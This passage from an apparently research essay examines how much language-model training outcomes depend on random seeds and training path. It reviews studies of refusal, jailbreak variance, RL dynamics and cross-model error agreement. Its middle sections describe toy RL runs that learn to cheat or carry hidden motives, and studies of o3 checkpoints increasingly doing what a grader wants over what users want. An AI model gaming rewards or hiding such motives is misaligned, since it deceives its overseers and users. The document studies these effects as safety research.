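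After the instruction training, the six models were within about one point of one another on refusal, following instructions and general ability. The preference training, which was not meant to affect safety, then cut the refusal rate of the web-text model by 32.2 points and that of the safety-text model by 24.0. The 8.2-point difference is about nine times its standard deviation across three seeds. The other four models gained little or no such protection. The safety text did not protect refusal in the same way when other text followed it.

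Longer pretraining did reduce this kind of path dependence. The 500 million tokens were about 1% of what the model had already been trained on. When Lu and colleagues started from a checkpoint trained on about 4 trillion tokens, the same amount was roughly 0.01%, and the effect almost disappeared. This result gives no assurance to a developer who enlarges the final stage in proportion to the rest of pretraining.

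Changing the pretraining seed affects a model's refusals much more than changing the post-training seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that refusal patterns correlate at 0.98 across post-training seeds and 0.81 across pretraining seeds. The gap between the two correlations was 0.20 at 150 million parameters, 0.21 at 300 million and 0.17 at 1 billion.

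### Why BERT gave the opposite answer

In the older work on BERT, the fine-tuning seed mattered more than the pretraining run. Changing only that seed produced about two thirds as much disagreement on the hard HANS pairs as changing both the seed and the base model. With two possible answers, the chance that two copies disagree is twice the variance of the answer, so fine-tuning accounts for about two thirds of the variance and the pretraining run for the rest.

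The BERT results differ from Yang and Park's partly because the researchers measured different things. The BERT figures count disagreements on single questions, while Yang and Park scored each model's average accuracy, in which luck on individual questions largely cancels. Averaging removes some of the variation from fine-tuning, so the base model accounts for a larger share of what remains.

The rest probably depends on how close a base model is to the border between two outcomes. The 100 copies of one BERT that McCoy and colleagues tested on HANS varied widely, so the strategy each copy learned depended on the fine-tuning seed. Of Yang and Park's 278 base models, 216 generalized no better than their threshold for a bad model and only 47 were borderline, so the fine-tuning seed had little effect on most of them.

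A model that predicts the next word keeps the output layer it learned in pretraining, whereas BERT needs a new one for each task. The new layer may make BERT's fine-tuning noisier, but it is probably not the main source of the noise, since Dodge and colleagues gained little by fixing the layer's initial weights.

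## Does reinforcement learning become more repeatable with scale?

Reinforcement learning may become more repeatable with scale in some respects, but there is little evidence from language models, and the argument relies mostly on small mathematical models. Larger batches should reduce the role of chance, and longer training should make runs converge on the same strategy when one earns more reward than the others. When two strategies earn the same reward, the starting model or chance early in training can determine which one a run learns, however long training lasts.

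### A model that produces its own training data

In pretraining, the developer chooses the text in advance, so the model's predictions don't affect which text it trains on next. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks, so each round of training changes the attempts the next round learns from. A strategy the model never tries earns no reward, so a small early difference in what it tries can change much of its later training data.

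One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post expected this influence of a model's behaviour on its own training data to be the main source of safety-relevant path dependence in future systems. They didn't expect it in ordinary pretraining, so their view of path dependence would depend on how developers build AI.

The research group Geodesic works through a small case in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*. A model chooses among three strategies, two of which earn the same reward while the third earns less. To put numbers on it, let A and B always succeed and earn 1, and let C always fail and earn 0. The model picks strategy i with probability πᵢ, which is proportional to e^θᵢ, where θᵢ is an adjustable score. On average, training changes each score at the rate

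πᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄),

where rᵢ is the strategy's reward and r̄ is the model's current average reward. The second factor is the same for A and B, but the first is larger for whichever the model tries more often. The lead therefore grows:

rate of change of ln(π_A / π_B) = (π_A − π_B) × (1 − r̄).

Here 1 − r̄ is the failure rate, so the lead grows only while the model still sometimes fails. If every attempt succeeded, none would beat the average and nothing would change.

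Under these equations, e^(−θ_B) − e^(−θ_A) also stays constant throughout training, which makes the outcome easy to calculate. The table shows A's share of successful attempts for two models that start with a 60–40 preference for A.

| Failure rate reached | Model that starts with 90% failures | Model that starts with 10% failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | |
| 50% | 69% | |
| 10% | 82% | 60% |
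| 1% | 92% | 70% |

A model that already succeeds nine times in ten amplifies its initial preference much less than one that rarely succeeds. On a fixed set of tasks, a more capable base model could therefore be less path-dependent. But a model learns little from tasks it already solves, so developers have good reason to choose harder tasks as models improve, and harder tasks would make the amplification stronger again.

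### Luck in the first few attempts

If strategies A and B start out equally likely, the average equations preserve the tie. Real training breaks the tie because it uses a limited sample of attempts. Under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model answers each question several times, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. With eight answers and a 10% success rate, 43% of groups contain no success and change nothing. About two thirds of the rest contain exactly one success, and in those groups training reinforces only the strategy that produced it.

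Geodesic simulated sampled runs that started with A and B equally likely, and the runs ended with very different mixtures of the two. The spread was smaller with larger batches and a lower learning rate, which a rough calculation can explain. Sampling adds random variation at each step, with variance proportional to η²/M, where η is the learning rate and M is the number of attempts per batch. After T steps, the total variance is proportional to η²T/M, or to η/M if the overall amount of training, ηT, stays fixed.

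Ten times as many attempts per batch should thus cut the variance to a tenth, and the standard deviation to about a third, before the feedback magnifies the remaining variation. Using extra computing power for larger batches should make runs steadier. If a developer instead uses it to train for more steps at the same learning rate, the feedback has longer to magnify the variation.

### When the rewards differ slightly

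Longer training can also bring runs together. Geodesic considered a model that can either solve a task honestly, which works on 80% of tasks, or cheat, which always earns the reward. In equations that average over the model's attempts, a model that is equally likely to do either at first ends up cheating. A model that rarely cheats at first learns the honest solution, then switches to cheating if training continues long enough. When attempts were sampled instead, some starting points led to a wide spread of outcomes after a fixed number of steps. Even a model that started out favouring honesty sometimes cheated early by chance and then learned to cheat.

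Given unlimited training, the average equations always reach the strategy with the highest reward, which in this example is cheating. Runs that differ after short training would therefore all cheat after long training.

Runs may also differ in ways that don't affect the reward but matter later. In another of Geodesic's examples, the model has a mixture of motives, two of which lead to the same actions in training but different actions in unfamiliar situations. Three runs with different initial mixtures had identical success curves during training but behaved differently on unfamiliar tasks. More training of the same kind would neither reveal nor remove the difference.

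Exact ties may be rarer in practice than in this example. As Geodesic points out, a model with a hidden aim would occasionally act on it during training and lose some reward. That small penalty could favour the honest motive in run after run, even if the honest motive was much less common at the start. Geodesic presents all of this as intuition and says it doesn't prove that the same effects occur in language models.

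### Repeated runs, from simulated robots to language models

Reinforcement learning had a reputation for results that varied widely with the random seed long before developers used it on language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

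Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi list random exploration, random events in the environment and noisy gradient updates among the reasons training runs are hard to compare when several agents learn together. Training a language model to answer fixed questions involves no random events in the environment, but it still involves random exploration and noisy gradient updates.

The closest thing to a seed study in language models is *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026), which trained a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model on multiple-choice arithmetic with three seeds per setting. Each question came with a suggested answer from another person, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the setting. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers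 per question, or 12,800 answers in all.

Soubki and colleagues then tested whether wrong suggestions swayed the models on 512 fixed questions. Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. The three seeds cannot have differed much, because the rate was so close to its maximum. Following a suggestion that is right more than a quarter of the time earns more reward than guessing among four options, so the reward pushed every run in the same direction.

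The same work describes how such a trait spreads with an equation from evolutionary biology:

change in the trait's frequency = covariance of ω and s,

where ω is the factor by which a training step changes an answer's probability, and s is 1 if the answer shows the trait and 0 if not. Suppose half of the answers show the trait, and one step makes those answers 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely. The trait then rises from 50% to 55%. Estimates from this equation closely tracked the measured changes. That is no evidence that separate runs agree, because the equation holds by definition within each run, even if two runs move in opposite directions.

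The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives better evidence that the starting point and the reward largely determine the result. It presents a formula that uses the spread of rewards among a model's answers to the same question to predict how fast reward will rise. With a single constant fitted on one run, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains in reward across 318 post-training runs. The unexplained variance, about 38%, includes luck, the formula's errors and other differences between the runs, so the comparison doesn't put a tight limit on seed variance. The report also found that behaviours relevant to alignment can become much more or less common during reinforcement learning, although the model's state beforehand helps to predict them.

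Small differences can accumulate in language models, too. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared pairs of runs that started from the same model but used different judges to score answers. The trait under study accounted for only 0.4 to 4% of the judges' total effect on training, but the two runs still drifted apart over 80 steps as each learned from its own samples. The judges differed by design, but a chance difference of similar size in the early samples would feed back into training in the same way.

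A larger training budget may matter more than a larger model if an ability is hard to discover. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied agents that had to switch to another action after their own failures, which went against an existing habit. When too few groups of attempts contained a success, the agents kept the habit. Above a threshold, they discovered the new behaviour and generalized it.

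Suppose the behaviour appears only in runs that get at least 20 successful groups, and that successes arrive independently. If the budget yields 10 on average, about 0.3% of runs reach 20. An average of 20 raises that share to about 53%, and an average of 40 raises it to more than 99.9%. A fourfold increase in budget would therefore take the behaviour from almost no runs to almost all of them, much like the all-or-nothing abilities described earlier. The researchers could not test this on a 7-billion-parameter model because it did not yet play whole games reliably.

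None of these language-model experiments repeats reinforcement learning with several seeds at more than one model size, so they can't show whether seed variance falls with scale. Geodesic lists how much outcomes vary across runs as an open question for language models, along with whether developers could spot and discard runs that start badly.

### Does variety act like more data?

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition and tests it on several training pipelines. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking, where a model works out what its grader wants and does that.

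To see why variety might have this effect, suppose a developer can run a million attempts and the model tries any given strategy once in a thousand.

| Environments | Attempts in each | Average uses of a trick that works in only one | Average uses of a strategy that works in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

With 1,000 environments, about 37% of runs would never try a given local trick, while the general strategy would get as much practice as before. Runs should therefore become more similar in their general strategies and less similar in their local tricks, because which tricks each run finds depends on chance.

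An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, supports the same conclusion if reward-seeking improves performance on average and carries over between environments at least as well as environment-specific skills do. A model that is less likely to seek reward at the start needs more varied training before reward-seeking becomes dominant. *Physics of RL* expresses hope for a regime in which "most microscopic details of training wash out", which would mean low path dependence, but the toy model cannot test that. It follows fixed equations without sampled attempts, so two runs with the same starting values and environments are always identical.

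The comparison with pretraining data holds only partly, because more attempts in one environment resemble repeated text. New environments are more like fresh text, since they give the model new evidence about which rule is right. The nearest parallel is the grammar experiment by Qin and colleagues described earlier, in which runs reliably settled on a general rule only when the training sentences were varied enough.

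Even if the prediction is right about which kind of strategy wins, different runs may learn different strategies of that kind. Reward-seeking and a sincere effort to do each task well both work across environments. If they earn equal reward in every environment, adding more such environments won't favor either one. Only environments where the two motives lead to different rewards can do that, so the kind of variety matters more than the number of environments.

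Testing whether reinforcement learning becomes more repeatable with scale would require many environments and many runs. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, came close to the required breadth, with over 100 sequences of training tasks and more than 250 unfamiliar test environments. They varied the agents' training history, which developers choose. Repeating each sequence with several seeds would show how much the outcome varies by chance.

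### A trend within one run

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning pushes a large model towards reward-seeking comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took checkpoints from a single capabilities-focused run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on invented documents to teach it that its grader wanted one thing and users or developers wanted another, then counted how often it did what each party wanted. Later checkpoints more often did what the grader wanted.

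Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), another write-up of the study, explains that the conflict is necessary because a reward-seeking model and one that pursues the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

The result shows the direction of change within one run. It can't show how much runs vary, however many checkpoints the team tested, because all the checkpoints come from the same run. In Geodesic's three-strategy example, a run that happens to favour A early on moves steadily towards A, so its checkpoints would show a clean trend, but a second run might show the opposite.

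The only other result is for Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on this model and found no such effect. The two models have different base models and training recipes, so the disagreement could come from either of these or from chance.

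## Can the trend be extended to frontier systems?

Extending the trend to frontier systems is reasonable for the overall loss but much riskier for behaviour. Developers can predict the loss of a very large model from small ones, and these predictions would fail if the loss varied much from run to run. But nobody has published repeated runs close to the size of a frontier system. The indirect evidence is from comparisons of models built by different companies, and falling path dependence is only one possible explanation for the results.

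### The gap in computing power

The largest published set of repeated pretraining runs appears to be the ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained, at about 15,000 GPU-hours each. Each run took about 9 × 10^21 arithmetic operations (FLOP), based on 7 billion parameters, 210 billion tokens and the common rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used under 10^26 FLOP, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this figure includes post-training, and a commenter there points out that Anthropic's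 largest models could have used more.

| Training | Computing used (FLOP) | Multiple of one 7-billion run |
|---|---|---|
| One 7-billion-parameter run | 9 × 10^21 | 1 |
| All ten of them | 9 × 10^22 | 10 |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | 11,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 57,000 |

If a developer splits the 57,000-fold increase in computing power evenly between parameters and tokens, each grows about 240-fold, which brings the model to some 1.7 trillion parameters. In theory, seed variance then falls to about a fifteenth of its value at 7 billion parameters. But the seed's share of the reducible loss falls only to a little under half, according to the earlier joint-scaling calculation.

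Measurements on small models cannot confirm a prediction about models thousands of times larger. Theory predicts that the standard deviation between runs falls eightfold between 410 million and 1.7 trillion parameters. Suppose the standard deviation follows an exact power law, and someone fits that law to ten runs at each of five sizes, evenly spaced between 14 and 410 million parameters, which is roughly what the repeated Pythia runs provide. Even if the fitted line gave exactly an eightfold fall, its 95% interval would run from about a twofold fall to a 34-fold one. The real uncertainty is larger, because the same law may not hold over the whole range.

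### A loss that small runs can predict

Extrapolations can work across large differences in scale. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting the model's final loss on the company's internal code from runs that used a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The gap in computing power between the 7-billion-parameter runs and most of the 2026 Claude models is about as large.

A successful prediction of a large model's loss is also evidence about seed variance, even though the developer trained the model only once. If the loss varied widely between seeds, a single run would usually land some way from the predicted value. For example, if losses were normally distributed around the prediction with a standard deviation ten times the actual miss, a miss that small would happen only about 8% of the time. So the loss of a very large model probably varies little between seeds, as it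 does in the repeated runs at smaller sizes.

Such predictions work best when the training recipe stays the same. The open study of noisy quadratic systems described earlier found that the Chinchilla formula, fitted to small runs, predicted larger runs less well as the gap in size grew. Predicting across generations of models is harder still. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses in November 2026 (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the first line would have badly underestimated the 2026 models.

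### Why a predictable loss leaves behaviour open

The loss is an average over so many tokens that a large change in a rare behaviour barely affects it. Suppose one token in a million depends on some behaviour, and one run gives the right token a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.01. Their average losses then differ by 0.0000045. The tightest set of repeated runs described earlier, Min's runs on repeated text, had a standard deviation of 0.0002, which is more than 40 times larger, so the two runs would look identical by loss even though only one has the behaviour.

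The GPT-4 report describes a task, hindsight neglect, on which accuracy had fallen as OpenAI's models grew but rose again with GPT-4. The task tests whether a model judges a decision by what was known at the time instead of by how it turned out. Although OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss, extrapolating the earlier models' accuracy on this task would have wrongly predicted a further fall.

Training after pretraining makes pretraining loss a weaker guide to a model's behaviour. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of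 the gain came from reinforcement learning. This difference resulted from the developer's choices, so it is not evidence of chance variation between training runs, but it does show how much of a finished model's behaviour the pretraining loss leaves undetermined.

### Models from different developers

Models from different companies differ in seed and usually also in data, architecture and training recipe. If such models behave alike on some test, two runs that differ only in the seed should normally be at least as similar. Comparing models across companies can therefore provide evidence about path dependence in frontier systems that nobody will train twice.

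Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those from other developers in its group on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, both overall and in every subject category.

Their measure has the same form as the error consistency κ described earlier, but uses probabilities. The observed agreement on a question is the sum over the options of

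p(option) × q(option),

where p and q are the two models' probabilities. The expected agreement for k options is

a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (k − 1),

where a and b are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer.

A drawback of this measure is that it also rises with the models' confidence. Two identical models that always put a probability of 0.7 on the correct answer and 0.1 on each of three wrong ones have an observed and an expected agreement of 0.52, so κ is 0. If the two models instead put all their probability on the same option for each question and are right 70% of the time, κ is 1. Better models may be more confident, which could help explain why the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other measures, though with more noise.

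*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured, without using probabilities, how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the team controlled for such factors. Their fitted equation for Helm predicts that two models from different companies give the same wrong answer 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52% of the time if both are one standard deviation less accurate.

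Unrelated models agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 70% of mistaken models choose one wrong option, 20% another and 10% the third, two unrelated models that are both wrong will agree 54% of the time. Errors in the answer key can raise agreement even more. Suppose 3% of the questions on a four-option test have the wrong option marked as correct, and two models otherwise make independent, random mistakes. If each model knows half the answers, the two agree on about 34% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each knows 95%, they agree on about 89%, because on most of those questions both gave the correct answer and the key is wrong. As models become more accurate, they could therefore look more alike on an old benchmark without sharing any faults.

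### Shared data and shared ancestors

Two other explanations are that developers draw on much of the same public text, and that many also train on text generated by other companies' models. Goel and colleagues left out pairs of models from the same developer to limit this problem, but this does not rule out copying between developers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Agreement that close is hard to explain without some common origin, but a study that sorts models by company would count the pair as independent.

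These confounds mainly weaken the claim that scale causes the rise in agreement. If more capable models are more alike because their developers' datasets overlap more, then repeating one recipe at larger sizes would show no such rise, since two seeds of one recipe share all their data at every size. Shared data is no reason to doubt that two seeds would agree at least as much as two companies' models do, because the seeds share their data too.

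The repeated Pythia runs, which hold the data fixed, suggest the same. Their chance-corrected agreement on science questions stayed at about 0.5 from 14 to 410 million parameters. Those models are far weaker than most on the leaderboards, so the result doesn't rule out a rise at larger sizes. But the trend between companies has not yet appeared in the experiment that would isolate the effect of size.

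### Do internal representations converge?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, is the more ambitious idea that large models come to represent the world in the same way. They compared which inputs each network treats as similar, and found that as image models improve, their representations become more like each other and more like those of language models. If this were true in general, the seed could not matter much in a large enough model, because every run would approach the same representation.

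Matching internal representations across runs would be better evidence than matching scores. Yang and Park's base models, described earlier, had almost the same pretraining loss but responded very differently to fine-tuning because their internal representations differed. Runs with the same representations should respond to later training in more similar ways.

The difficulty is that some measures of similarity rise with the size of a network even if there is nothing to find. One common measure, centred kernel alignment, takes each pair of inputs, computes how similar the pair looks to each network, and scores the match from 0 to 1. If two networks' activations are pure random noise, with d units and n inputs, the expected score is about

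d / (n + d).

With 1,000 inputs, the similarity score between two networks that have nothing in common is 0.09 for 100 units and 0.80 for 4,000 units, so wider networks seem to converge even when they are unrelated. Some versions of the measure subtract this bias, but not every comparison uses them.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić made a related objection in 2026. After they corrected the scores for what chance alone would produce at each network size, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but different networks still placed the same inputs close together. That leaves a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which large models represent the same inputs as similar, such as two pictures of similar things, but may differ in overall structure. This version is compatible with runs that generalize differently on unfamiliar inputs.

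### What is different about the frontier

Several features of frontier training could stop the trend from continuing, even if it is real for small models.

Training runs differ most in an all-or-nothing ability when about half of them acquire it, and frontier models are always acquiring new abilities. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, an ability that is uncertain (acquired by some runs but not others) over a tenfold range of computing power would stay uncertain at the frontier for about 1.4 years. If frontier models gained 100 such abilities a year, about 140 would be uncertain at any time, however large the models became. The number would shrink only if the uncertain ranges narrowed or new abilities arrived more slowly.

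Post-training is also growing in importance, and there is much less evidence that it is repeatable at scale. In reinforcement learning, a model's own attempts become its training data, which can magnify small early differences. A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* expected a similar feedback loop in language models from techniques that have a model write out its reasoning. Pachocki suggested that companies slow AI development by agreeing on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic warned in reply that such limits would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. Training effort would then shift away from pretraining, where repeated runs agree best.

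A third problem is that developers keep changing their recipes, and some changes work only at scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes algorithms that help little, or even do harm, in small training runs but help more as computing power grows. His hypothetical example is a mixture-of-experts design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. Researchers therefore can't measure how repeatable a frontier recipe is just by running it at small scale, because the small version may behave badly for reasons that disappear at full size. Testing an older recipe that suits small models would measure the repeatability of that recipe instead.

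Successive models from one company may also be less independent than they look. The commenter on backslashN's post thinks it likely that both OpenAI and Anthropic continue the pretraining of existing models instead of always starting again. If so, several releases could descend from one set of initial weights and share the random effects of that original run. They would resemble one another even if training were highly path-dependent, and an outsider comparing them would wrongly conclude that it was not.

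### How little ten matching runs rule out

Suppose that every run in an experiment behaves the same way. The experiment still leaves room for runs that behave differently. If a fraction p of all possible runs differ, the chance that n independent runs contain none of them is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

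| Runs, all alike | Largest share of differing runs still compatible | Chance that the next run differs, if every share was equally likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 20% |
| 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 30 | 10% | 3% |
| 59 | 5% | 1.6% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.3% |

The second column is a worst case, and the third is a rough best guess given no other information. Both are uncomfortably high for three runs, which is as many as most of the larger experiments used. Even after ten runs, more than a quarter of all possible runs could turn out differently.

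Better evidence takes a lot of compute. Bringing the worst case down to 5% takes 59 runs. These would take about 900,000 GPU-hours at 7 billion parameters, and about twelve times the compute used to train Grok 4 at 10^26 FLOP per run.

These figures also assume that the experimenter can tell when runs differ. If one run gives a dangerous reply to one request in a million and another never does, testing each on 100,000 requests has about a 90% chance of missing the difference. In a service that answers a billion requests a day, the first run would give about a thousand dangerous replies daily. Detecting rare differences takes many runs and many tests of each, so a single benchmark score from each of ten models is unlikely to reveal them.

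The bound can also be too cautious, because it assumes no prior knowledge about the behaviour being tested. There is good reason to expect every run to learn a skill that helps on almost every page of text, such as copying a name from earlier in a passage, so the same three matching runs are more convincing for such a skill. The bound is most relevant to behaviour that the training data barely rewards or penalises, which includes much of what safety researchers worry about.

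### Three expectations

People who expect little path dependence at the frontier rely mainly on how well results replicate. The commenter who would bet on "basically no path dependence" in most current architectures made this argument in 2022. Another commenter added that induction heads form at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes and designs, though the timing seemed sensitive to how a model encodes word positions. Repeated pretraining runs have since supported this view for overall scores and simple mechanisms. Replication is weaker evidence about other properties, because researchers generally replicate average results.

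Others expect a good deal of path dependence, citing fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and small early changes that affect where training ends up. Most of their evidence comes from small models or short training on little data, so it shows that training can be path-dependent but not that frontier pretraining is.

A third group expects the answer to vary. *speculation on path dependance in large language models*, a post from January 2023, offers the vague suspicion that some aspects of a language model are quite path-dependent and others much less so. In the comments on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Kirk argued that path dependence is easier to show than its absence. A single pair of runs that behave differently is enough to show it, but ruling it out requires establishing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. He therefore thought nobody had conclusively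 shown any existing training process to have low path dependence.

The asymmetry is real, but it can be overstated. A developer only needs to know whether two models match closely enough on the behaviours that matter for a particular decision, not on every input, and repeated training runs can test this one behaviour at a time.

Kirk also suggested asking whether developers want high or low path dependence, and treating it as something they can choose. The evidence on learning-rate warm-ups, larger batches and more varied training data gives this idea some support. If he is right, the trend at the frontier depends partly on what developers decide, so nobody can predict it from a curve fitted to small models.

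### Experiments that could decide

The most useful experiment would repeat training at several sizes with the same recipe and the same number of tokens per parameter. It could use ten runs at each of 0.7, 7 and 70 billion parameters, with 30 tokens per parameter as in the existing 7-billion-parameter runs. Together these would need about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of it for the largest size. That is about a tenth of a 10^26 FLOP run and less than 2% of the estimate for Grok 4. Theory predicts that the standard deviation falls by a factor of about 3.2 between the smallest and largest models, and ten runs per size are enough to detect this drop.

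Experimenters should record more than the loss and a few scores. A commenter on the path-dependence post proposed comparing the probabilities that separate runs assign to each token, focusing on the tokens where they differ most, and then checking whether an ability that only one run has at the halfway point is present in both at the end. The commenter also suggested plotting the loss on such tokens over time. A smooth decline would suggest steady learning, while a sudden drop would suggest an ability that a run either acquires or doesn't, which would point to higher path dependence. The proposal concerned repeated runs of GPT-2 whose checkpoints were already public, so a first version would take few resources.

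Researchers could test the hardest part of the question by adding to the pretraining data a small amount of artificial text that two different rules explain equally well, as in the grammar experiments. They would then count how many runs at each model size learn each rule. If all runs of the larger models learn the same rule, scale reduces this kind of path dependence. If the runs still split between the rules, falling variance in the loss is weak evidence about behaviour that the data leaves open.

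Without repeating any pretraining, frontier developers could post-train one large base model several times with different seeds and publish how much refusals, reward-seeking and other safety measures vary. This would give only a lower limit on the total variation between training runs, since refusals in the smaller models that Chang and colleagues tested varied more with the pretraining seed than with the post-training seed. A wide spread would still show that, for that recipe, a frontier system's safety behaviour depends on chance even when its base model is held fixed.
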